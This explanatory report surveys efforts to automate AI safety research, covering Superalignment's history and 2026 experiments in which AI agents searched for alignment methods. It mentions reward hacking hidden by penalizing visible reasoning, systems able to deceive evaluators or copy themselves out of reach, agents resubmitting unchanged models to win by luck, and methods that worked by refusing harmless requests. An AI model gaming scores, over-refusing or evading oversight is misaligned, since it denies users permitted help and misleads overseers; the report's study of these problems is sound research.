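# Can AI systems automate the design of safer and more controllable AI?

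## What it means to automate AI safety research

Automating AI safety research means using AI systems to do the research that makes AI systems safe. This work includes finding out why a model lies under pressure, thinking of a training method that stops it, writing the code, running the experiment and judging whether to trust the result. People did all of this for most of the field's history, but AI systems now do some of it. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, OpenAI and Anthropic were using language models before late 2025 to interpret the inner workings of other models, monitor their written reasoning and spot attempted misuse. The first experiments in which AI systems searched for better safety methods on their own came in 2026.

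### Basic terms

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to try to do what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. As Transformer points out, an aligned system may still be too incompetent to succeed, and one perfectly aligned with a fraudster would run a phishing campaign for them.

*Controllability* is the degree to which people can direct, correct, restrict or shut down an AI system. A system can be controllable without being aligned, and the reverse. Operators can control a system with bad aims if they can see what it is doing and switch it off, but they might find it very hard to correct one with good aims once much else depends on it. Safety research covers both properties, though the literature on automating that research deals mostly with alignment.

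A language model first learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to shape how it behaves, which is called *post-training*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats post-training as a tool for making models both safer and more controllable. Its *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* lists ways of training models without human labels alongside control protocols for systems that may be deceptive. An *AI agent* is a model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps. It can search the literature, write a program, run it, read the output and try again. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring the answers.

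Sycophancy is one example of an alignment failure. A sycophantic model might correctly answer "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, then agree with a user who insists that it is Sydney. A researcher could try to fix this by post-training the model on conversations in which the assistant politely sticks to the truth when a user presses a false belief, then comparing its scores on a sycophancy benchmark before and after. But a model that had learned to contradict everybody could also score well on a crude benchmark. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) therefore added two checks for sycophancy and nine other failures. They measured whether the retrained model had become worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and they tested it on a held-out benchmark that the researcher never had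 access to.

### Dividing up the work

How far AI can automate safety research depends a good deal on the type of research. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Forethought, sorts the work by purpose in *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026). *Empirical research* is designing and running experiments when the experimenter already has some idea of the goal. *Conceptual research* is work on that idea: what alignment should mean, how to achieve it and how to measure it. *Direct alignment work* makes a particular system more aligned, for instance by auditing the data a company is about to train it on, or by monitoring the system during training. Cotton-Barratt likens empirical research to science and direct work to engineering.

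He counts the design of benchmarks as conceptual work, which is perhaps surprising, because in current practice it goes hand in hand with experiment and is often the hardest part of it. Agents might run every experiment competently and still depend on people to tell them what to measure. He also expects empirical safety work to be automated without special effort, because automating it takes much the same skills as automating capability research (research that makes AI systems more able, as opposed to safer). If he is right, safety research would then be limited mainly by a shortage of good measures.

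Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, asks instead how anyone can tell whether a piece of research is good. His *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) distinguishes three situations. In the first, researchers can judge the work by whether a number improves, such as the rate of sycophancy. Much other research resembles *normal science*, in which colleagues ask whether an experiment was well made, whether the hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts next. One of Carlsmith's examples is an experiment by Baker and colleagues on reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. They penalized a model for bad intentions visible in its written reasoning, and found that this hid the cheating without removing it. No single score establishes that finding, but other researchers can repeat the experiment and test rival explanations.

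The last category is research that people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it, as in philosophy or forecasts of the distant future. Carlsmith calls this conceptual research too, and his examples include attempts to define agency formally and early proposals for supervising systems more able than their supervisors. He classifies research by how people can evaluate it at the time, regardless of how deep the thinking is. Relativity counts as normal science, even though it was a great conceptual advance, because physicists could check it with mathematics and observation. A topic can also move between categories. Researchers first discussed deceptive AI purely in theory, then became able to run experiments on it as models improved.

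Cotton-Barratt and Carlsmith use "conceptual" somewhat differently. Cotton-Barratt counts a new benchmark as conceptual work whatever happens to it afterwards. By Carlsmith's criterion, it would move closer to normal science once someone could test whether its scores predict behaviour outside the benchmark.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, four researchers at AISI (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) call a task *crisp* when success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment. A *fuzzy* task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Fuzzy tasks are not always a problem. People recognise pictures of buses very well, for example, although nobody can specify exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus. The problem is with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is also systematically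 flawed, which the researchers call *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*. As a historical example, they note that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the existence of a luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, without supporting evidence.

They expect alignment research to contain many fuzzy tasks. Capability researchers can train a model and run a benchmark, but alignment researchers ultimately want to know whether a powerful system would do serious harm in the world, and they can't release it to find out. They have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for AISI's alignment team, suggests that this lack of safe feedback from outcomes may be part of what makes a task fuzzy.

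The table places four tasks on all three scales. The placements are approximate, since even work that looks well-defined involves judgement calls. For example, an agent that searches for a model's failures has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript.

| Task | Purpose (Cotton-Barratt) | How people judge it (Carlsmith) | Supervision (Bowkis and colleagues) |
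|---|---|---|---|
| Find a training method that lowers a sycophancy score | Empirical research | By a number | Mostly crisp |
| Test whether training against visible bad intentions removes reward hacking | Empirical research | As normal science | Crisp to run, fuzzy to interpret |
| Audit the data on which a company will train its next model | Direct work | By a number where the faults are known, otherwise by inspection | Fuzzy |
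| Decide whether all the evidence together shows that the next system is safe | Conceptual research | Largely by thinking about it | Fuzzy and hard to supervise |

### From Good to Superalignment

The idea of using machines to design better machines is older than the field of AI safety. The mathematician I. J. Good raised it in a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He predicted that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In the better-known *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses humans at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better ones. Good wrote that it would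 be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

That proviso includes the idea of automated safety research, since the machine itself is to supply the method of control. It also implies the difficulty, which is that the machine must be docile before anyone has its advice on how to make machines that way.

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed a way around this in his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, in March 2022. He borrowed the software term "minimum viable product" (MVP), which means the simplest version of a product that is already useful. A complete solution to alignment might be too hard for human researchers, but he argued that they would not need to find one if they could build a system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning its more capable successors.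 His reasoning was that judging an idea is often easier than having one, so people could pick the best of a hundred or even a million machine-generated proposals. He also acknowledged that such a system might be close to one that speeds up general AI progress even more.

OpenAI made this its official plan the following year. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, that aimed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of computing power. The team was to develop a training method in which AI systems help people evaluate difficult work, check the resulting model with automated searches for bad behaviour and suspicious internal processes, and deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its procedures caught them. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the whole problem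 of aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than people), and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

The team lasted less than one year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never received close to the promised share and that the company's leadership routinely turned down its requests for more. One of them said that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%. They all spoke anonymously and OpenAI did not respond to the reporter, but Leike publicly complained of "struggling for compute" as he left. The episode is evidence about the company's priorities, but little evidence about whether the plan could have worked, because the team did not get far enough to try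 it. Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic and still pursues the same goal.

### The case for automation

Supporters of automating safety research start from the shortage of researchers. Transformer gives an estimate that about 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, the first of its GPT language models, and about 600 by 2025. That is still a small part of AI research. Carlsmith thinks the worst prospect is that AI labour greatly speeds up capability research while safety work still depends on human researchers, who are slow and scarce.

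AI labour is comparatively cheap. Chen and colleagues estimated that one of their research agents cost roughly $4 an hour, while they paid their human researchers $150. The $4 covers only the fee for running the agent's own model, and an hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of an expert's. Even so, a laboratory with money and chips can add research agents far faster than it can train new scientists.

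The work left to people limits how much automation can speed up research. Leike has spoken of automated researchers that do thousands of years' worth of work every week. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, an essay on the OpenAI plan, tests this idea with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If machines do a fraction *p* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole goes faster by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *p*). Automating 90% of the work makes it at most ten times as fast. Fitting even one thousand years of work into a week requires a factor of 52,000, which means automating about 99.998% of the work. In the essay's more realistic case, an AI system writes papers that would each take a person 100 hours, and a person reads and judges each one in an hour. Human reading time then limits the speedup to about a hundredfold.

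The remaining argument is that the goal is modest. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, describes a plan in which people need only build a trustworthy human-level AI researcher, which then helps solve the rest. Carlsmith defends this by arguing that if people could work out how to align a superintelligence without help, they could also align an expert-level researcher, since that can be no harder. But they might be able to align only the expert-level researcher, in which case they would need its help to align a superintelligence.

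Good's difficulty applies here too, because building a machine to solve alignment already requires some alignment. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* compares this to writing a compiler, the program that translates a programming language for the machine, in the language it translates. Programmers solve this by first writing a crude compiler in another language. Similarly, researchers could align a weak system with existing methods, such as training on human ratings of its answers, and use it to help align a slightly stronger one. According to the essay, this approach works only if the automated researcher is easier to align than a superintelligence. It may be easier, partly because research is a narrower goal than human happiness and because many copies of a human-level system may do the work of one far more capable system. But a system able to do everything an alignment expert does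 is already general enough to deceive its evaluators or copy itself out of their reach. If it is just as hard to align as a superintelligence, people have two systems to align instead of one. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher quoted in Transformer, considers current models' good behaviour as chatbots very little evidence about more capable systems that work independently.

### Alignment MVP and hand-off

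Leike required only that his minimum viable product (MVP) be aligned enough to accelerate research. Carlsmith's stricter definition has since become a common reference point. He defines an *alignment MVP* as AI labour that safely performs all the intellectual tasks of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts.

*Hand-off* is the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe and sound. Building an alignment MVP doesn't necessarily mean reaching hand-off, and Carlsmith is right to distinguish the two. An expert-level system might be safe because people still supervise it, and this could remain true of a system well above human level. Supervision need not delay every step, since people could let the research run, read it as it appears and step in only when they find a fault.

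Hand-off could also come too early because, unlike the existence of an alignment MVP, it depends on what people do and not on the AI system's abilities or conduct. If the output grows faster than people can read it, or competitors add pressure, a laboratory may stop seriously checking its agents' work while they still fall short of expert level.

### Four roles for people

A person can do research, check it, make decisions about it or take responsibility for it. A scientist in a small laboratory may have all four roles, but automation can separate them, so it is rather vague to say that people "stay involved" in automated research.

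AI safety research involves both doing the work (proposing methods, writing code and running experiments) and checking whether the results are correct and support the researcher's claims. AI systems already take part in both. In the work of Chen and colleagues, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed repairs and trained the target models, while monitors built on the same model read the agents' code and rejected methods that broke the rules.

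*Deciding* means choosing which failures to work on, which benchmarks count, how much computing power a project gets, and whether the evidence is good enough to release a system. In that study, people chose the failures and the benchmarks. Bowkis and colleagues expect this role to change as automation advances. At first, people set the targets and assemble the evidence into a safety assessment. Later, the agents propose whole research directions and increasingly write the assessment too, and people become more like a funding body that reads what its grant-holders submit.

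A person or organisation *answers* for the research if they have to explain their decisions to others and bear the consequences of wrong ones. Even where people make every decision, there may be nobody who answers for the research. For example, OpenAI's leaders decided how much computing power the Superalignment team received, but when Kahn asked the company about the promised 20%, it gave no answer.

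Hand-off, in Carlsmith's sense, means that people no longer do or check the research. It leaves open who decides to train the next system. People do and check research today partly because AI systems cannot yet do either well enough, and that reason may no longer apply as the systems improve. Such improvement does not remove the reason for holding someone accountable for a decision in the same way, because that reason never depended on people being better researchers.

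## Experiments in which AI agents searched for better alignment methods

In two experiments in 2026, AI agents did most of the work between choosing a research problem and interpreting the results. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described agents that looked for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) published the first version of their study of sycophancy and nine other failures as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and later retitled it. Both teams worked with Anthropic, and both use the term *automated alignment researcher* (AAR) for an agent that proposes alignment methods, runs the experiments and revises its ideas based on the results. They chose *outcome-gradable problems*, whose solutions a computer can score, so the agents could try one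 idea after another without waiting for a person to review them.

An earlier and simpler system, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026), starts from one example of bad behaviour by a model. It writes variations on the example to find out what else triggers the failure, adds harmless counterparts so that the model does not become overcautious, and retrains the model on both, mixed with ordinary training data. On an outside benchmark, this cut the sycophancy rate of a small open model from 68% to 42% and hardly changed its scores on two tests of knowledge and reasoning. A3's agents chose the data and the training settings, but in the main experiments the training method was always supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. In the two later experiments, the agents could also choose the method.

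### The research loop

The August study has the more orderly procedure. In each run, four agents first search the web for earlier work on one failure and write a shared survey that explains each method in enough detail to reproduce it. Five research agents then work on the failure in parallel. Each gets a briefing that defines the failure, names the benchmarks and gives the target model's current score on each, but contains none of the test questions.

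A research agent reads the survey and the results so far, ranks a few candidate methods and writes up its first choice as a short paper. The paper must describe the training objective and the data and cite at least five earlier works. The agent writes it before training anything and cannot change it later, which stops the agent from inventing a rationale to suit the result. One monitoring model then reads the code and rejects any method that uses benchmark data or copies a stronger model's answers. Another compares the code with the paper and rejects the method if the paper misdescribes it or leaves out something needed to repeat the experiment.

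If both monitors approve, the method trains the target model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program scores the trained model and returns the result, which goes to a leaderboard and a forum where the other agents can read it and reuse the code. The agent then starts a new session with a memory file of what it has already tried and proposes another method. The cycle repeats for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop rising.

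It is not clear which parts of this loop matter most. Chen and colleagues ran versions without the forum, the survey or web access, and removing the forum seemed to worsen results the most. But they ran each of these versions only once, and results differed more between repeated runs of the same setup than between the versions.

Wen and colleagues gave their agents more freedom. The agents had a forum and shared code storage, but no set order of work. In development runs, a fixed sequence of steps had led to worse results because agents rushed into full training without testing their hypotheses. Without the sequence, they tended to run a quick, small test first. The August study fixed the order of the steps anyway, which allowed its monitors to review every method before it ran.

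### A weak teacher and a strong student

If AI systems become much more capable than people, the people training them will make mistakes that the systems would not. Researchers study a small version of this problem by using a weak model in place of the person. EleutherAI describes the standard set-up, which comes from work by Burns and colleagues. A small model learns a task and then labels new examples, with some errors. A larger model, the student, trains on those labels. Another copy of the larger model trains on the correct labels, to show how well the student could have done.

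The score is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR), the share of the distance between the weak teacher and the strong model's best performance that the student covers:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (strong model's best score − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the questions right and the strong model gets 80% right when it trains on correct labels. A student that reaches 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 missing points, a PGR of 0.75. A student that matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

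In the April study, the models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. The teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and the student had four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's language models, then reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including the computing power for the experiments.

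This comparison is less informative about human researchers than it looks. Two people could have worked at most 336 hours between them in seven days, even without sleep, and they were tuning existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The 0.23 shows roughly how well the published methods could do on this task after careful tuning, but not what two experts would have found in 800 hours of looking for something better.

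Many of the methods that the agents found are easy to follow. One of the simplest, which the researchers list as "MDL Curriculum", reached 0.68:

1. The weak teacher labels every training example and gives its confidence in each label.
2. The strong student trains only on the half of the examples with the most confident labels, going through them twice.
3. The same student then trains on all the examples, going through them three times and making adjustments half as large.

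The idea is that a weak teacher is right more often when it is confident. The student therefore learns the reliable pattern first, and smaller adjustments in the last step make it less likely to lose that pattern when it trains on the doubtful labels.

A more elaborate method reached 0.93. It looks for a signal in the strong model's internal activity that separates better answers from worse ones, and gives more weight to the teacher's labels that agree with that signal. It also checks, without using labels, whether the model prefers the same answer when the two answers swap places, and it combines the verdicts of 16 separately trained copies. Wen and colleagues report that they could still understand such methods in far less time than they would have needed to think of them.

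### From chat to maths, code and a production model

A method that works on one set of chat data may depend on some peculiarity of that data. The researchers therefore applied two of the agents' methods to judging solutions to maths and programming problems. They could adjust the settings for the new tasks but not change the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers, the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code.

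Wen and colleagues attribute that last result to the method's heavy reliance on what the strong model could already do before training, since this model was much worse at judging code than maths. The method may therefore be less useful for tasks or models where that ability is weaker.

They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. The best configuration gained 0.5 points on a test of helpfulness, which was within the noise. The Decoder's headline said the results "vanished in production", which is a fair description of the trial, but the trial was small. Anthropic's summary describes the method as the agents' most effective, whereas Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had reached 0.78 on the chat data, well below the agents' best. The method uses the strong model's own preferences to correct the teacher's labels, and on the production data those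 preferences were too weak to correct much. The researchers suspect that they elicited these preferences poorly, since they asked the model only for a one-letter choice between two answers and never let it reason first.

There is good evidence that the agents solved the problem they were given, some evidence that the solution works on related problems of the same size, and no evidence yet that it helps with a commercial model. Anthropic notes that the problem was unusually well suited to automation because it had a single objective measure of success.

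### Ten alignment failures

In the August study, agents were given a task closer to everyday alignment work. They were asked to reduce a known fault in a model by training it further. They worked on open models with two to seven billion parameters, and for each fault the researchers picked a model that had plenty of room to improve.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On every benchmark, the score is the *closed fraction*, the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that the trained model closes:

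closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 on a benchmark with a maximum score of 1 has closed 0.3 of the 0.4 gap, or 75%. This fraction resembles PGR but is not comparable to it. The fraction measures progress towards a perfect score, which a small model may be unable to reach by any method, while PGR measures progress towards the best score that the same strong model achieved with correct labels.

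The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap they closed on each benchmark. The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. Suppose one method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, while another closes 60% on all three. The first method has a higher ordinary average (63% against 60%) but a lower geometric mean (43% against 60%). If it made no progress on the third benchmark, its geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore gains little by perfecting its results on an easy benchmark while neglecting a hard one.

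The agents made progress on all ten failures, but how much varied widely. The table lists the best result that Chen and colleagues reported for each failure in August, and the size of the larger model on which they later tried a leading method.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed | Larger model (times the original size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal and ignores what the user wants | 96% | 2 |
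| Deception | States under pressure what it otherwise treats as false | 82% | 4.5 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% | 2 |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that comes in a disguise | 67% | 1.8 |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 2 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% | 3.7 |
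| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% | 4.7 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | 2.7 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | 2 |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% | 2 |

The figure for sycophancy is low partly because it is a geometric mean. The best method closed 68% of the gap on one of the three benchmarks and 33% on another, which implies that it closed less than 10% on the third.

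The sycophancy results also show why it helps to let agents choose the training method. Chen and colleagues repeated that search with the agents restricted to supervised fine-tuning, the technique that A3 used. The agents closed no more than 6% of the gap, even when they could build any training data they liked. In the unrestricted search, the winning agent took a frozen copy of the model, altered its internal activity to make it less sycophantic, and trained the model to match the altered copy. Chen and colleagues ran each restriction only once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but 6% is far below 26%.

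That winning method combined known techniques, which was typical. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on published work. The agents were good mainly at selecting, combining and adjusting techniques they had read about.

### Tests the agents had not trained for

The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. Some of these benchmarks were more demanding than others. The one for prompt injection had the model use software tools, whereas the agents had worked with text tasks. The one for power seeking used unseen games from the same collection that the agents had been using.

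For each failure, the researchers then chose the leading method that did best on the held-out benchmark and tested it in two more ways. First, they repeated its training recipe on a larger model, which in four cases came from a different model family. Performance on the held-out benchmark improved each time. Second, they used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI system puts another through simulated conversations and grades its behavior. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length.

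The audit results are more uneven than the benchmark results. Petri's scale here runs from 1 (safe) to 10. After prompt-injection training, the score in three-turn conversations fell from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the way to 1 and in line with the 79% on the benchmarks. For deception, the agents had closed 82% of the benchmark gap, but the audit score fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way to 1. The judge grades the worst moment of each conversation, so the audit is stricter than a benchmark that averages over many questions. Still, a model that scores 5.7 remains quite deceptive under pressure, despite the 82% benchmark result.

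Training against a failure can also damage the model in other ways, and the study's check for this was rather coarse. It disqualified a method only if a capability score fell by more than chance could explain. The study tested instruction following with 200 prompts, so the check could catch only drops larger than about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten reported methods passed, yet all ten made the model worse at following instructions, and for five failures the loss was between 9.5 and 12 points. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but ten out of ten are hard to explain that way, even though the runs shared test prompts and some of the models. Anthropic announced that the agents had found fixes "without degrading capabilities", but a check this coarse can't establish that.

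The researchers also ran week-long searches on two much larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Twelve agents worked on each model and used Petri to score ten kinds of bad behaviour together, so that they could detect methods that reduced one kind by making another worse. The agents reduced all ten kinds in both models, and the average audit score fell from 6.2 to 4.9 on the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 on the larger. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 did similar work on an unfinished version of the stronger Opus 4.8.

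The main obstacle in the week-long searches was excessive refusal. A model that declines more requests does less harm, and the agents repeatedly found methods that worked by increasing refusals. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the top-scoring method scored more than twice as high as the best acceptable one, but it failed the researchers' check because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. Of the 73 submissions that failed a check, 69 failed this one. The ten kinds of safety were fairly compatible with each other but harder to reconcile with usefulness.

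### The comparison with human researchers

To compare the agents' ideas with people's, the researchers recruited 28 specialists. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (two and a half on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to devise a training method under the same rules as the agents. They could use AI assistants to search for papers and write up their ideas, but not to come up with them. The specialists produced 30 ideas covering seven failures. The researchers implemented each idea and used it to train the target model three times.

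The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960 in model fees, while a single human idea cost up to $1,200.

On deception, the six human proposals closed 20% of the gap on average, while the agents' methods closed 85% on average over several runs. This comparison favors the agents because it sets the average human proposal against the best method from each run. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one, which implies that the best human method closed between 60% and 70% of the gap. The two methods were similar. Both record the model's answer to a plain question, ask the question again with pressure added (for example, an offer of a tip for the desired answer), and train the model to give its original answer. The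 agents' version added pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. This taught the model to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything it read.

The largest difference between the two sides is that the people could not iterate. An agent saw its score on each benchmark, fixed the weakest point and tried again, while a person submitted a design and never learned how it scored. The geometric mean makes this disadvantage much worse, since an idea that does well on two benchmarks and slightly harms a third gets zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Some of those ideas may have needed only the kind of correction an agent makes on its second or third attempt.

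On the other four failures, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to overtake the best human idea, so their early attempts were generally worse than it. This suggests that their advantage came more from making many attempts, with feedback after each, than from starting with better ideas. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no measurable difference. Chen and colleagues see the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine what they find. They do not treat it as a direct comparison between agents and people, and accept that specialists at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have done better than their recruits.

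### How far the best of 150 scores can mislead

Another reason to discount the agents' figures is that each is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Every score contains some luck, and picking the highest tends to select a lucky one.

A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. The benchmarks averaged about 200 questions each. If a trained model gets 75% of 200 questions right, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 3 percentage points. If the untrained model scored 50%, the gap to a perfect score is 50 points, so a 3-point error in the score becomes a 6-point error in the fraction of the gap closed. Combining three such benchmarks reduces this last error to about 3.5 points.

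If all 150 methods truly closed 50% of the gap, the highest of 150 independent scores would be, on average, about 2.6 standard errors, or 9 points, above the true value. The winner would appear to close 59% of the gap without being any better than the rest. In reality the methods differ, and only the best few have a chance of coming first. With ten equally good contenders, the winner's score would be about 5 points too high on average.

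The true figure could be lower, because all the methods are tested on the same questions and so share some of the luck. It could also be higher, because training the same model twice gives slightly different results and AI judges are not perfectly consistent. Since the overall score is a geometric mean, luck matters most on the weakest benchmark. For example, a method that closes 70%, 35% and 8% of the gap on three benchmarks has an overall score of 27%. Gaining six points by luck on the strongest benchmark would raise this by less than one point, but gaining them on the weakest would raise it to about 32%. Some agents resubmitted unchanged models to try to get a higher score by chance.

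Averaging over several runs does not remove the inflation, because each run contributes its own winner. The human figures are inflated too, but much less, because the best of six proposals tends to owe less to luck than the best of 150. On deception, an inflation of 5 to 9 points would explain a good part of the lead over the best human idea, though probably not all of it.

The remedy is to retest the winner on data that played no part in choosing it. The methods still worked when tested on the held-out benchmarks. But the published comparison with human ideas uses the benchmarks on which the agents had been competing, so its results are still inflated. The PGR of 0.97 in the April study may also be inflated, because agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. The 0.94 on maths is better evidence for that method.

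An additional experiment suggests that the last part of the search achieved little. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different points on the leaderboards for deception and prompt injection. For deception, the winner scored 5.7, no better than the 5.4 scored by a method from the middle of the ranking. For prompt injection, the middle method gained 6.2 points and the winner 6.6. The researchers suggest that there may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks beyond a certain point, or that small models can't become much safer with half an hour of training. Luck could also have contributed to the rankings near the top. They tested only four methods for each of the two failures, too few to distinguish between these explanations.

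### Why the title changed

The paper's title changed from a claim that automated researchers can "Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures" to a claim that they can "Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures". The abstract's wording also became more careful, with the agents now "largely" preserving general capability and the human researchers developing "one-shot" methods.

The researchers' own tests show that "well-characterized" is a substantial condition. When they gave a team of agents only one benchmark for prompt injection, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on it. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2% and −12% of the gap, with the negative figure meaning that the model did worse than before training. They repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team working on a different benchmark. All three teams raised their scores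 on their own benchmarks, but the average change on benchmarks they had not seen was close to zero.

Agents given one benchmark thus found a way to improve scores on it, while agents given several found methods that also worked beyond those benchmarks. Chen and colleagues could not tell beforehand which single benchmark would lead to the more general method, so they recommend using as many as possible. Researchers have spent years building benchmarks for sycophancy and jailbreaks, but there may be none for a failure they have only just noticed.

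## Research questions that have no score to optimise

Suppose engineers notice that a coding agent sometimes reports a task as finished after quietly dropping the hard part, and no benchmark for this exists yet. Before an automated researcher can search for a fix, somebody has to decide whether the behaviour deserves months of work or is a quirk that will disappear with the next model. Somebody also has to invent a measure, which means deciding how much an agent may leave out before its report counts as false. If the measured rate falls to zero after retraining, the model may have become honest or may just have learned to write vaguer reports. If the rate doesn't fall, a researcher has to judge whether the idea was wrong or the experiment was too small to tell.

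The agents in the two Anthropic studies rarely had to work without a score. People had chosen the problems and benchmarks beforehand, and an agent could drop an idea when its score stopped rising. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

### Agents on unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents whole research projects with no score attached. The researchers did not want to rely on blind peer review, partly because its verdicts are inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many machine-written papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

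In a *shadow evaluation*, an agent receives the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as if it were a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the findings, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first, partly from AISI, is about whether one can split a language model's persona into separate traits and adjust each by changing the model's parameters. This is an alignment question because such traits affect how readily a model hacks its reward. The second is about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as clinical records. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when changes in the data make such a model less accurate, but not when the changes are harmless.

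Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model fees, rented graphics processors, web access and several AI reviewing tools. People stepped in only to repair a software fault, extend the original deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors they could not fix. Instead, the agents surveyed the literature, repaired their own computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. They objected to poorly motivated data and experiments, conclusions that did not follow, a lack of new contributions and very dense writing.

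Most of the damage came from how the agents handled disappointing results. The persona agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tested six approaches on artificially altered data and gave up on all of them within fourteen hours. It then concluded that the model's internal workings contain no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". The agent's own AI reviewer had made the same objection, that six failed statistics do not show that every statistic would fail.

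The agents did little in response to such warnings. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewing agent never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a new approach, though both had more than half of their model budget left at the end. The AI reviews contained many of the experts' criticisms but mixed the fatal ones with many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight.

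Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table project with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent did find real-world data to test on, but it spent most of its money on small experiments within about two days and had little left for a proper test. It again produced no new contribution, so the failures do not seem limited to one model or one set of tools.

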